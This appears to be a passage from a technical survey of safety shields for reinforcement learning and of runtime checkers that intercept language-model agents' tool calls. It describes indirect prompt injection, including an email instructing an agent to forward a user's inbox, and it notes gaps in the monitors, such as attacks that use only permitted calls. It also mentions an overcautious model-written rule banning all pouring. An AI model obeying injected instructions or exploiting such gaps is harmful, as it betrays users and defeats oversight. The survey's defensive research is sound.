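A shield can also do its computation while the agent is running. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a service robot that drives down a corridor and has to choose a direction only at the end. During the drive, the shield analyses the situations that the robot might meet there. This avoids storing results for situations that never arise, but the analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait.

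### Why limits on each step are not enough

Risk accumulates over steps, so limiting the risk of each step does not keep the total risk low. An independent 1% chance of a crash at each step becomes about 63% over 100 steps. Jansen and colleagues' shield has this weakness because it evaluates each action as if the agent would act as safely as possible from then on. But the agent may take another borderline risk at the next step, which the shield will evaluate in the same way.

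*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the choice this leaves to designers. In its example, the chance of disaster within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and an agent meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield that uses only the current state may permit the action every time, while one that also tracks earlier risks can block it the second time. The review still favours the shield without memory, on the grounds that the alternative is harder to compute and restricts an agent because of past risks that did no harm.

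A shield can keep track of earlier risks by giving the agent a risk allowance and treating the remainder as part of the state. If the allowance is r and an action fails immediately with probability p, the allowance after a success is (r − p)/(1 − p). An agent that starts with 0.1 can take ten actions with a 1% risk each, after which its allowance is about 0.005 and the shield refuses an eleventh. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a shield can keep the total risk within a strict limit during and after learning if the probabilities relevant to safety are known. Earlier methods with strict guarantees relied on linear programming, which scales poorly.

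Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that a shield cannot in general both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In outline, their proof uses a robot that enters one of two rooms, each with probability ½. In each room it can take a safe action or one that certainly causes damage, and the total probability of damage must not exceed ½. A policy that takes the damaging action in only one room, whichever room it is, stays within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms exceeds it.

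When the robot is in the left room and proposes the damaging action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the action in both rooms, the total risk is 1, and if it refuses the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. Shields that allow no risk avoid this problem because they block the damaging action in both rooms.

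Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that chance did not lead it to. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the limit is met. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the opposite and does guarantee the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no risk.

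The most useful compromise is a shield that learns which risky actions the agent tends to propose. It begins by permitting only the safest actions and records what else the agent proposes. After each run, it adds the proposed actions that would keep the total risk within the limit even if the agent used every permission it had. In the example, the shield might permit the damaging action in the left room and then always refuse it in the right. The shield must not update its permissions during a run, because it could then permit the action in whichever room the robot entered, and damage would be certain.

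Heck and colleagues tested the shields on models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. In a drone-delivery task with 1,859 states and a risk limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% risk of reaching a bad state. A shield that tolerated no risk permitted 21% of the agent's choices. The shield that learned between runs permitted 54%, with a total risk of 16%. A version of Jansen and colleagues' rule permitted every choice, so the risk stayed at 24%. When the agent in the same task acted at random, the learning shield permitted no more choices than the shield that tolerated no risk.

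The learning shield was also slower, handling about 700 decisions per second in the drone task compared with 2,700 for the shield that allowed no risk, and it needed about 430 megabytes of extra memory. These demands are modest for a robot that makes a few decisions per second. But the shield needs the exact probabilities of the whole model. The experiments also measured how many choices the shield permitted, which may not reflect how much reward the agent earned.

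### Deciding from a set of possible states

A robot often does not know what state it is in. The usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it. The agent could use the history and the known probabilities to compute a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and finding a policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general.

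*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* avoids this problem by tracking only the set of possible states, called the *belief support*. It updates this set the same way a supervisor updates its state estimate when some events are hidden. The shield permits an action only if every set that might result is *winning*, meaning that some policy can still meet the specification from that set.

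The exact probabilities do not matter, because the specification requires the agent to reach the goal with probability one and never enter a bad state. A policy that achieves this from one belief also achieves it from any other belief with the same possible states.

Ignoring the probabilities can make the shield very cautious. Suppose a robot is about to switch on a light in a room that may contain leaking gas. The prior probability of a leak is 1%, and the gas detector misses 1% of leaks but never gives a false alarm. After a clear reading, the probability of a leak is only about 1 in 10,000, but the shield still forbids switching on the light because a leak is possible.

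If the specification only forbids bad states, the model may contain extra transitions, as the water-tank abstraction could. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra transition out of a dead end could make it look safe. The shield keeps the goal reachable but cannot force the agent to reach it. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action will reach the goal with probability one, though possibly after a very long time.

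The experiments compared agents trained with and without a shield on six small navigation tasks. Some agents also received the set of possible states as an extra input. Only the shielded agents explored safely, and agents trained without a shield sometimes still acted unsafely after training. The shield also sped up learning considerably in some tasks. Knowing the possible states helped too, but less, because this input does not include what an action may lead to.

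The paper uses an example with three regions to explain how a shield affects learning speed. One region always leads to the goal, another is a harmless dead end, and the third occasionally leads to disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the good region in only a third of its attempts. It may take a long time to abandon the others, particularly if the dangerous region offers a shorter route to the reward. A shield that blocks the other two regions lets the agent spend every attempt in the good one. However, this requires finding a winning policy in advance, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

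*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the probabilities that belief supports leave out. The designer writes logical safety rules, and a program uses noisy sensor readings to estimate how likely each action is to be safe. The shield reweights actions instead of blocking them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the action's estimated probability of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the agent would choose action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, and the actions are safe with probabilities 0.5 and 0.99. The shield changes the probabilities of choosing A and B to about 0.67 and 0.33, which reduces the immediate risk from 40% to 34%. This makes the agent safer but sets no limit on the risk. In exchange, the calculation is smooth enough for a neural network to learn through it.

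These shields usually look only one or a few steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) extend them to *options*, sequences of actions that the agent selects as a unit. They train a neural network on the one-step safety estimates to predict how likely a whole option is to finish safely. In navigation tasks in a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with one-step shields, and the agents performed the task equally well. Shielding whole options depends on the network's estimates, which may be wrong.

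### Continuous motion

Position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm that lists states cannot handle them directly. One solution is to divide the possible values into a grid and treat each cell as a state. Yin and colleagues call the result a symbolic model, and say that a controller built for it can be translated back to the original system.

In the braking example, a car drives towards a wall. Suppose each grid cell covers one metre of distance and 1 m/s of speed, and the car is in the cell for 50 to 51 metres from the wall and 20 to 21 m/s. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it ends up between about 39.3 and 40.8 metres from the wall, travelling at 21 to 22 m/s. This range overlaps two cells, so the grid model is nondeterministic even though the car's motion is deterministic. A shield based on the grid must be safe for both outcomes, and the algorithm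 for safety games can compute it as before.

The guarantee carries over to the real car only if the model includes every cell the car can reach. Computing these cells exactly can be difficult, and simulating a few starting points in each cell may miss some of them. The number of cells also limits how fine the grid can be. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and one with six has a trillion.

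*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes *model predictive shielding*, a form of the Simplex architecture that uses a backup controller instead of a grid. Before the agent's next action takes effect, the shield simulates that action followed by k steps of a backup policy, such as braking. If the simulation ends in a state where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, the shield permits the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The designer needs only one backup policy and an accurate simulation, but as in other Simplex designs, the safe set depends on what that backup can do.

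*Control barrier functions* adjust the agent's command instead. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive exactly when the state counts as safe. For every such state, there must be a command u within the system's limits that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and γ is a positive constant. The inequality lets h decrease quickly when it is large, but not at all when it is zero. If it always holds, h after time t is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

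For the car, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If u is the acceleration, the inequality becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second, a car 80 metres from the wall may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake as hard as it can. With γ = 2, the car may still accelerate at 2 m/s² until it is 54 metres from the wall. A larger γ therefore gives the agent more freedom but makes the shield intervene later and more abruptly.

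The shield passes on the agent's command if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. For many vehicles and robots, finding this command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. Finding h is the difficult part. The distance d would not work as h, because its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes, so near the wall no command could satisfy the inequality. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right and that the shield acts continuously. A computer that updates the command at intervals needs an extra margin, as the braking monitor did.

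Jansen and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that uses barrier functions to restrict how a learning agent explores.

### Learned and uncertain models

All these shields require some knowledge of how the environment behaves. When the probabilities come from data, a designer can replace each one with a range that probably contains the true value. Suppose a robot has tried an action 1,000 times and failed 10 times. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 4.9%. For 95% confidence that the bounds on 1,000 such estimates all hold at once, each bound must rise to about 8%. Halving the margin above the estimate takes four times as much data.

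Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields for such ranges. They prove that every policy their shield permits is safe for all the probabilities in the ranges, and that the shield permits every such policy. When the ranges come from samples, the guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, meaning it holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, which is separate from the risk the specification allows.

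The claim that this shield permits every safe policy seems to conflict with Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, but the two papers probably describe different kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues' shield uses only what the agent has done in the current run. If the robot had to announce in advance how it would divide its risk between the two rooms, a shield could enforce the limit without ruling out either safe policy.

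An *adaptive* shield updates its model as the agent gathers experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities during exploration and recomputes the shield from them. The designer must decide how often to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept to get better data. The shield has the least data at the start, when the agent explores most, and if it blocks an action from then on, the agent may never collect the data that would show the action is harmless.

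Other methods work without an explicit model. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a risk allowance but estimates each action's risk with a neural network called a backup critic. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, which is usually lowest early in training. The theoretical results focus on deterministic environments, but the paper suggests that another learned function could divide the allowance among several possible outcomes.

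A shield can also look ahead by simulating possible futures in a learned model. Like tests, simulations cover only some of the possible futures, and running more of them does not correct errors in the model. For example, if the model's training data included no ice, the simulations will not include skidding on ice.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Fulton and colleagues for designers who can list the plausible environments in advance. The method prepares several models, each with a proof of safety, and uses incoming data to choose among them. The proofs apply only if one of these models is accurate.

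### Several agents

A single shield for a group of agents needs a model that covers all their positions together. Suppose ten cars drive in a line, and a model distinguishes 40 speeds for each car and 100 distances between neighbours. The joint model has about 10³⁴ states. If each car instead has its own shield, based only on that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, each shield needs a model with 160,000 states. Adding an eleventh car does not change the size of these models.

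Splitting a shield in this way is called *compositional shielding*, and Heck and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling that applies it to groups of learning agents. Each shield's safety guarantee depends on an assumption about the other agents. In the line of cars, the assumption is that the car in front never slows down faster than its brakes allow. That car would violate the assumption if it hit something, but its own shield prevents this. The argument starts with the first car, whose safety does not depend on the cars behind it, and then covers each following car in turn.

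The reasoning fails if the assumptions are circular. If two robots approach a narrow doorway and each shield assumes the other robot will give way, both may enter. If each shield makes its robot wait for the other, the robots block each other, as conflicting supervisors can. A fixed priority rule solves both problems, but the lower-priority robot may have to wait even when it has time to go first. A central shield could avoid this delay, but it would need the larger model and reliable communication with both robots.

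### Guarantees and costs compared

The reward these methods sacrifice cannot be compared directly across the published experiments. Jansen and colleagues' shield raised scores in games with heavy penalties for failure, and Ascari and colleagues' shield matched the performance of less cautious methods, while Heck and colleagues counted permitted choices. The methods differ more clearly in what the designer must know and what the shield guarantees.

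| Method | What the designer needs | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the relative risk of each action | Transition probabilities | No limit on total risk | Hours of computation for large models |
| Permissions learned between runs | Exact transition probabilities | Total risk stays within the limit | Memory, and blocked choices until the shield has enough data |
| Sets of possible states | Every possible transition | No violations | Blocks actions because of very unlikely states |
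| Grid abstraction | Every cell reachable from each cell | No violations | Number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Backup controller | A verified backup and an accurate simulation | No violations | Blocks actions from which this backup cannot recover |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable h | No violations | Finding h |
| Ranges of probabilities | Samples of each transition | Total risk stays within the limit, with a stated confidence | Large amounts of data, or extra caution |
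| Learned critic | Experience from training | Depends on the critic's accuracy | Weak protection early in training |
| Separate shields for several agents | Valid assumptions about the other agents | No violations if every shield works | Unnecessary waiting |

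## Runtime rules for language-model agents, 2025–2026

The shields described so far need a model of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Designers of an agent that reads email, queries databases and edits files rarely have one. Schneider faced a similar problem, since his monitors watched programs that nobody could analyse. But a language-model agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, and each call has a name and labelled arguments that ordinary software can check. From 2025, several research groups built enforcers that act on these calls.

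### Intercepting the tool call

Many earlier defences worked on text. Some repeated the user's request after every tool result, or put the result between special markers and told the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Others used a classifier to detect suspicious passages. All of these fail whenever the model or the classifier misses an attack. The newer enforcers let the model propose anything and check what it asks the software to do:

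1. The model generates text that contains a tool's name and arguments.
2. Software parses this text into a call, such as a refund of 30 dollars on order 17.
3. A checker compares the call with its rules.
4. If the checker admits the call, the tool runs, and the software adds the result to the text that the model receives next. If the checker refuses it, the tool doesn't run, and the software adds an error message instead.

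*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The task on the list is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Hiding instructions in data that an agent will read is an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. The model proposes the forwarding email, and the checker blocks it. The error message gives the reason and repeats the original task, so the model then posts the summary.

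In supervisory control terms, tool calls are controllable events. Their results, and whatever other people do to the same files and accounts, are uncontrollable. The checker must also see every call. One version of Shi and colleagues' system runs between the agent and its tool servers and needs no change to the agent's code, but it cannot check tools built into the agent.

### A refund rule as an automaton

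Suppose a customer-service agent must follow the rule "a refund only after an identity check, and at most one per order". For a single order, let c be true at a step where an identity check confirms the customer, and let r be true at a step where the agent refunds the order. Each step is one tool call, so c and r are never true together. In LTLf, the temporal logic for finite runs, the rule is

((¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r) ∧ G (r → ¬X F r).

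The first part requires that no refund come before a confirmed check, which also covers runs with no refund at all. The second part requires that no refund follow another. At the last step of a run, X F r is false because there is no next step, so a run may end with a refund. The formula is equivalent to this automaton, which starts in "unchecked":

| State | Identity confirmed | Refund | Any other call |
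|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked | checked | violated | unchecked |
| checked | checked | refunded | checked |
| refunded | refunded | violated | refunded |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A run satisfies the rule if it ends in any state except "violated". The checker refuses every call that would move the automaton into that state. After a refusal, the automaton stays in its current state because the call was not executed.

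The sequence *look up order, confirm identity, refund, send receipt* takes the automaton through the states "unchecked", "checked", "refunded" and "refunded", so the checker allows all four calls. In the sequence *look up order, refund*, the refund would take the automaton from "unchecked" to "violated", so the checker blocks it and the model receives an error with an instruction to check the customer's identity first. If that check succeeds, the checker allows one refund of the order and blocks any more, whatever reason the model gives.

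Translating the original sentence means settling some questions it left open. The proposition c depends on the result of the identity check, because otherwise a failed check would also allow the refund. For r, the designer has to decide what happens if the refund tool times out. If r counts attempts, the customer may never receive the money. If it counts only confirmed refunds, a second attempt may pay the customer twice, so counting attempts is safer.

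The automaton also covers only one order. The software can keep a separate copy for each order number, or the designer can use a rule language that compares the arguments of different calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules as statements about all the calls in a run. In their style of notation, where c′ ≺ c means that call c′ came before call c, the second half of the rule becomes

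for all refund calls c and c′, if c′ ≺ c then c′.order ≠ c.order.

A simple limit of one refund call per session would be wrong, because it would refuse a customer who returns two orders.

### Rules about a single call

In AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action, or ask the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec plugs into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, and can check rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. The conditions are small Python functions, so to enforce the refund rule, a programmer would have to write one that searches the record for a confirmed identity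 check and an earlier refund.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. The first was RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 instructions to write risky code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

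In the second setting, a household robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% when the rules were applied. In the third setting, AgentSpec prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios for an autonomous vehicle. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run of the household or code agent.

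These results compare AgentSpec only with unguarded agents, and the researchers wrote the code rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The tests therefore show that such rules can stop known dangers, but are weaker evidence that they can stop new ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

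Each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, for example allowing Slack messages only to Alice's account. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model may propose changes as tool results arrive.

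Such changes are sometimes necessary. In the email example, the agent learns only from the to-do list that it needs to read more emails and post on Slack. But the hidden instruction also calls for a new permission. Progent does not try to tell the two apart. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, it tests whether a new policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent runs this test with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, text and other data can be true. If the condition holds, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it immediately. Otherwise a person must approve it or a preset rule must decide, so the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval.

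Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten types of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, Progent also did better than six earlier defences, including three injection detectors that raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

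In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This made the tests demanding, but it also meant that the guarantee about growing permissions did not contribute to the results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions, which automatic approval does not prevent. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so reviewing them need not take much of the user's time.

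Progent cannot stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as making the agent prefer a particular product, or attacks on the text the agent shows its user. Its check uses only the current call and policy. Enforcing "at most one refund per order" would therefore require changing the policy after each refund, which would depend on the language model that proposes the changes.

### Rules about the whole run

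*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which directly enforces rules about the order and number of calls. Each rule is a *contract* with two LTLf formulas: an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that every refund stays within the authorised limit. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment and does not count the violation against the agent.

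Each formula is equivalent to a finite automaton. ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each call into what remains to be satisfied, rather than building the whole automaton in advance. Once an identity check has confirmed who the customer is, for example, the first half of the refund rule simplifies to "true". ContrAgent refuses any proposed call that would make a guarantee simplify to "false", because no continuation could then satisfy that guarantee. The computation needed to check each call does not grow with the length of the run.

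No single call breaks a liveness rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation message", so ContrAgent has no call to refuse. It reminds the model of any unmet obligation at the end of the session and reports a failure if the model still does not act. A stricter contract can require the confirmation message to be the next call after the refund. ContrAgent then refuses every other call until the agent sends the message.

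Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which gives agents customer-service tasks in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare. The written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
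| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a smaller model, the prompted procedure blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The smaller model completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a checker can't make the agent more capable.

The researchers also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent would have completed one fewer ordinary task. Another version reduced the rate to 0.79%, but it had learned its contracts from the attacks used to test it. Neither figure is directly comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because the rates without a defence differ and a replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. ContrAgent also took its list of legitimate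 recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which would not be available in a real deployment.

The contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench by 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the uncaught runs to missing rules, since correcting errors in the most important test of a tool's result raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. ContrAgent extends software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the three researchers list an affiliation there, so an independent test would be useful.

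### Checking a plan before any tool runs

A refusal may come too late to save a task, because the agent may already have taken steps it cannot undo. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, therefore has a language model first write a complete plan, in the form of a diagram of stages connected by tool calls and conditions. The program verifier Dafny checks that each call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules.

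In one example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not yet flown any part of the trip. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if this is at most 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because it can reach the cancellation without checking for flights already taken. Soteria sends this diagnosis back to the model, which repairs the plan. In the experiments, the model could retry up to eight times, after which Soteria used the best partly verified plan.

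The verifier covers all paths by keeping a formula for each stage of the plan that describes every value the variables could have. A tool call adds whatever the tool's description guarantees about its result, and a condition such as "at most 24 hours" narrows the possible values. The plan must therefore work for every result that the tool descriptions allow, much like a strong plan in automated planning. Ready-made sub-plans for common procedures help plans meet this requirement. In one experiment, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with them, compared with 38 of 60 without.

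The model executing the plan may depart from it, so Soteria also checks every call during the run. If Soteria rejects a call, the model can use the plan's remaining steps to find another way to proceed.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other guards on 207 tasks. The tasks came from airline and retail customer service, and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. Of the other guards, NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check explicit rules. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, one of four models tested. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed without violating a rule, and the second is the share of all tasks, completed or not, without a violation.

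| Guard | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% and 82% | 47% and 88% | 12% and 56% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54% and 82% | 39% and 87% | 9% and 70% |
| AgentSpec | 56% and 86% | 38% and 89% | 9% and 47% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 50% and 84% | 30% and 89% | 5% and 65% |
| Soteria | 88% and 100% | 90% and 100% | 19% and 100% |

The absence of violations is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment counted violations of the same rules that Soteria enforces. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The increase in completed tasks is better evidence that planning helps. But planning did not provide the guarantee. When Soteria verified its plans but did not check calls during the run, only 80% of runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini were free of violations.

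Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 cents to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task was enough, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents. But Soteria completed only 19% of the Toolathlon tasks, while the unguarded model completed 30%, ignoring violations. Soteria's verification also depends on accurate tool descriptions and does not accept plans with loops.

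### Predicting a violation

ProbGuard, by the three developers of AgentSpec and a fourth researcher, intervenes earlier than a rule about a single call would. According to He and colleagues, it is a monitor that predicts violations with a learned *Markov chain*, which is a Markov decision process without choices and so gives only the probability of each next state. Xiao and colleagues write that it acts when the estimated risk reaches a threshold.

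Suppose that in 40% of past runs where a household robot filled a mug with water, it then took the mug to a desk with a laptop, and that half of those visits ended with water on the laptop. The estimated risk is then 20% as soon as the mug is full. A monitor with a 15% threshold would intervene at that point, whereas an AgentSpec rule about pouring would not trigger until the last step. Intervening early leaves more time to prevent the accident, but four out of five of the interrupted runs would have ended harmlessly.

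The chain includes the robot's behaviour, so the prediction holds only while the robot keeps acting as it did in the recorded runs. A new language model or a hidden instruction could change the probabilities. Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shield avoided this dependence by calculating the risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible after the current action.

Evidence on how well runtime monitors work in homes is still limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a household-agent study in which runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

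### Language models as checkers

A language model can also act as the checker, as in NeMo Guardrails and the SOPBench comparison, but its verdicts are harder to reproduce. A checker with fixed rules always gives the same verdict on the same record of calls, although the agent may propose different calls the next time. Over three trials on SOPBench, ContrAgent's results in each domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, while the results of methods that relied on a model to apply the procedure varied by 2 to 4 points.

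Fixed rules are also faster. ContrAgent's check took 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo, compared with about 50 for a classifier and 500 for a language model that selects tools. A half-second delay per call adds ten seconds over 20 calls.

Language models can block permitted tasks or let violations through. On SOPBench, the second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but also blocked most of the permitted ones. In He and colleagues' airline tests, NeMo Guardrails left violations in 18% to 40% of tasks, depending on the model.

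Language models have the advantage of being able to assess the meaning of a text. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some only changed the agent's written reply. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent conversations, ContrAgent identified unsafe behaviour better than GPT-4o, scoring 91.8% against 74.4% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But AgentAuditor, which gives a language model access to earlier cases, did better still. The R-Judge cases that ContrAgent missed depended on meaning.

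A fixed rule also applies as strictly to trivial violations as to serious ones. Xiao and colleagues used contracts to score customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 and found no task that the model completed four times in a row without a violation. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times in a row without a violation rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

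### When a permitted call leads to a violation

Checking one call at a time is enough to enforce the refund rule. The automaton can enter "violated" only through a refund, and the checker can block any refund, so the rule satisfies Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition.

In the one-step software rollout, the rule is that no release may go live after an incident. A checker that applies this rule would allow *start*, because the run will satisfy the rule if no incident occurs. If one does occur, the rollout may finish without another tool call that the checker could refuse. ContrAgent refuses a call only if every continuation would break a contract, whereas a supervisor must refuse it if uncontrollable events alone could lead to a violation. An engineer could add a rule against *start*, but would first have to work out by hand what the deletion algorithm computes.

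Two rules can also leave an agent unable to obey both. Suppose one contract requires an email to the customer immediately after a refund, and another forbids emails to a customer who has opted out. ContrAgent tests a set of contracts for conflicts by checking whether some run can satisfy them all. These two pass, since any run without an opt-out can satisfy both. But if a customer opts out and the agent then issues a refund, the first contract requires an email that the second forbids. ContrAgent would permit the refund because it checks each contract separately. The specification for the coffee machine had a similar fault.

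Soteria comes closest to looking ahead, because its verifier accounts for every result a tool might return. But it tests only plans that a language model has written, so a correct plan may still exist even if it rejects eight. If the agent departs from a verified plan, the runtime check covers only the calls already made and the one proposed.

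## Synthesised supervisors for language-model agents and the cost of refusals

Gu and Zhu apply the deletion algorithm of supervisory control to the tool calls of language-model agents, to give the agents a supervisor that looks ahead over every uncontrollable event. They also study an overhead that the classical theory leaves out, since a refused agent can propose again and each proposal takes another call to the model. Their work is theoretical and uses a software-release agent as an example, and they ran no language model.

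### Approvals that an action uses up

A Petri net consists of *places*, which hold *marks*, and *transitions*, which move them. A place stands for a fact or a resource, such as an unspent approval, and a transition stands for an action or event. A transition is *enabled* if every place it takes marks from holds enough of them. When it *fires*, it removes those marks and adds marks to other places. The state of the net is its *marking*, the number of marks in each place. Most authors call marks "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid that word because it also means the units of text that language models process.

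Suppose *approve* puts one mark in the place "approved" and *execute* takes one out, so each execution uses up an approval. If the software recorded the approval as a flag instead, reading the flag would not clear it, and an attacker could reuse one approval many times. Some conditions, such as "no freeze is in force", should still hold after being read. For these, a transition can take a mark and put it straight back.

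The *state equation* shows that executions never outnumber approvals. Let M₀ be the initial marking, let y count how often each transition has fired, and let C record how many marks each transition adds to each place, minus the number it removes. Every marking M that the net can reach satisfies

M = M₀ + Cy.

If there are no approvals at the start, the line of this equation for the place "approved" is

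M(approved) = y(approve) − y(execute).

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so y(execute) ≤ y(approve). This proof works for any number of approvals and does not require listing the states.

No finite automaton can express the rule if the number of approvals is unlimited. The rule allows n executions after n approvals but not after fewer, so the automaton would need a different state for each number of approvals, and it has only finitely many states. If at most 100 approvals can be unspent at once, 101 states are enough to count them.

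The place "approved" is a *monitor place*, which enforces a linear inequality on the number of firings. Another example is a place that starts with 20 marks and loses one at every tool call, which limits the agent to 20 calls. A monitor place is maximally permissive for its own rule if the supervisor can refuse every transition that takes marks from it. The task may still block, because the agent can reach the limit before it finishes.

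Marks can also carry data. If *approve* labels its mark with a cryptographic hash of the approved software, and *execute* accepts only a mark with a matching hash, nobody can use the approval of one version to release another. ContrAgent, the contract checker by Xiao and colleagues, uses simpler numeric tests, which compare one quantity, such as the number of calls to a tool, with a fixed bound.

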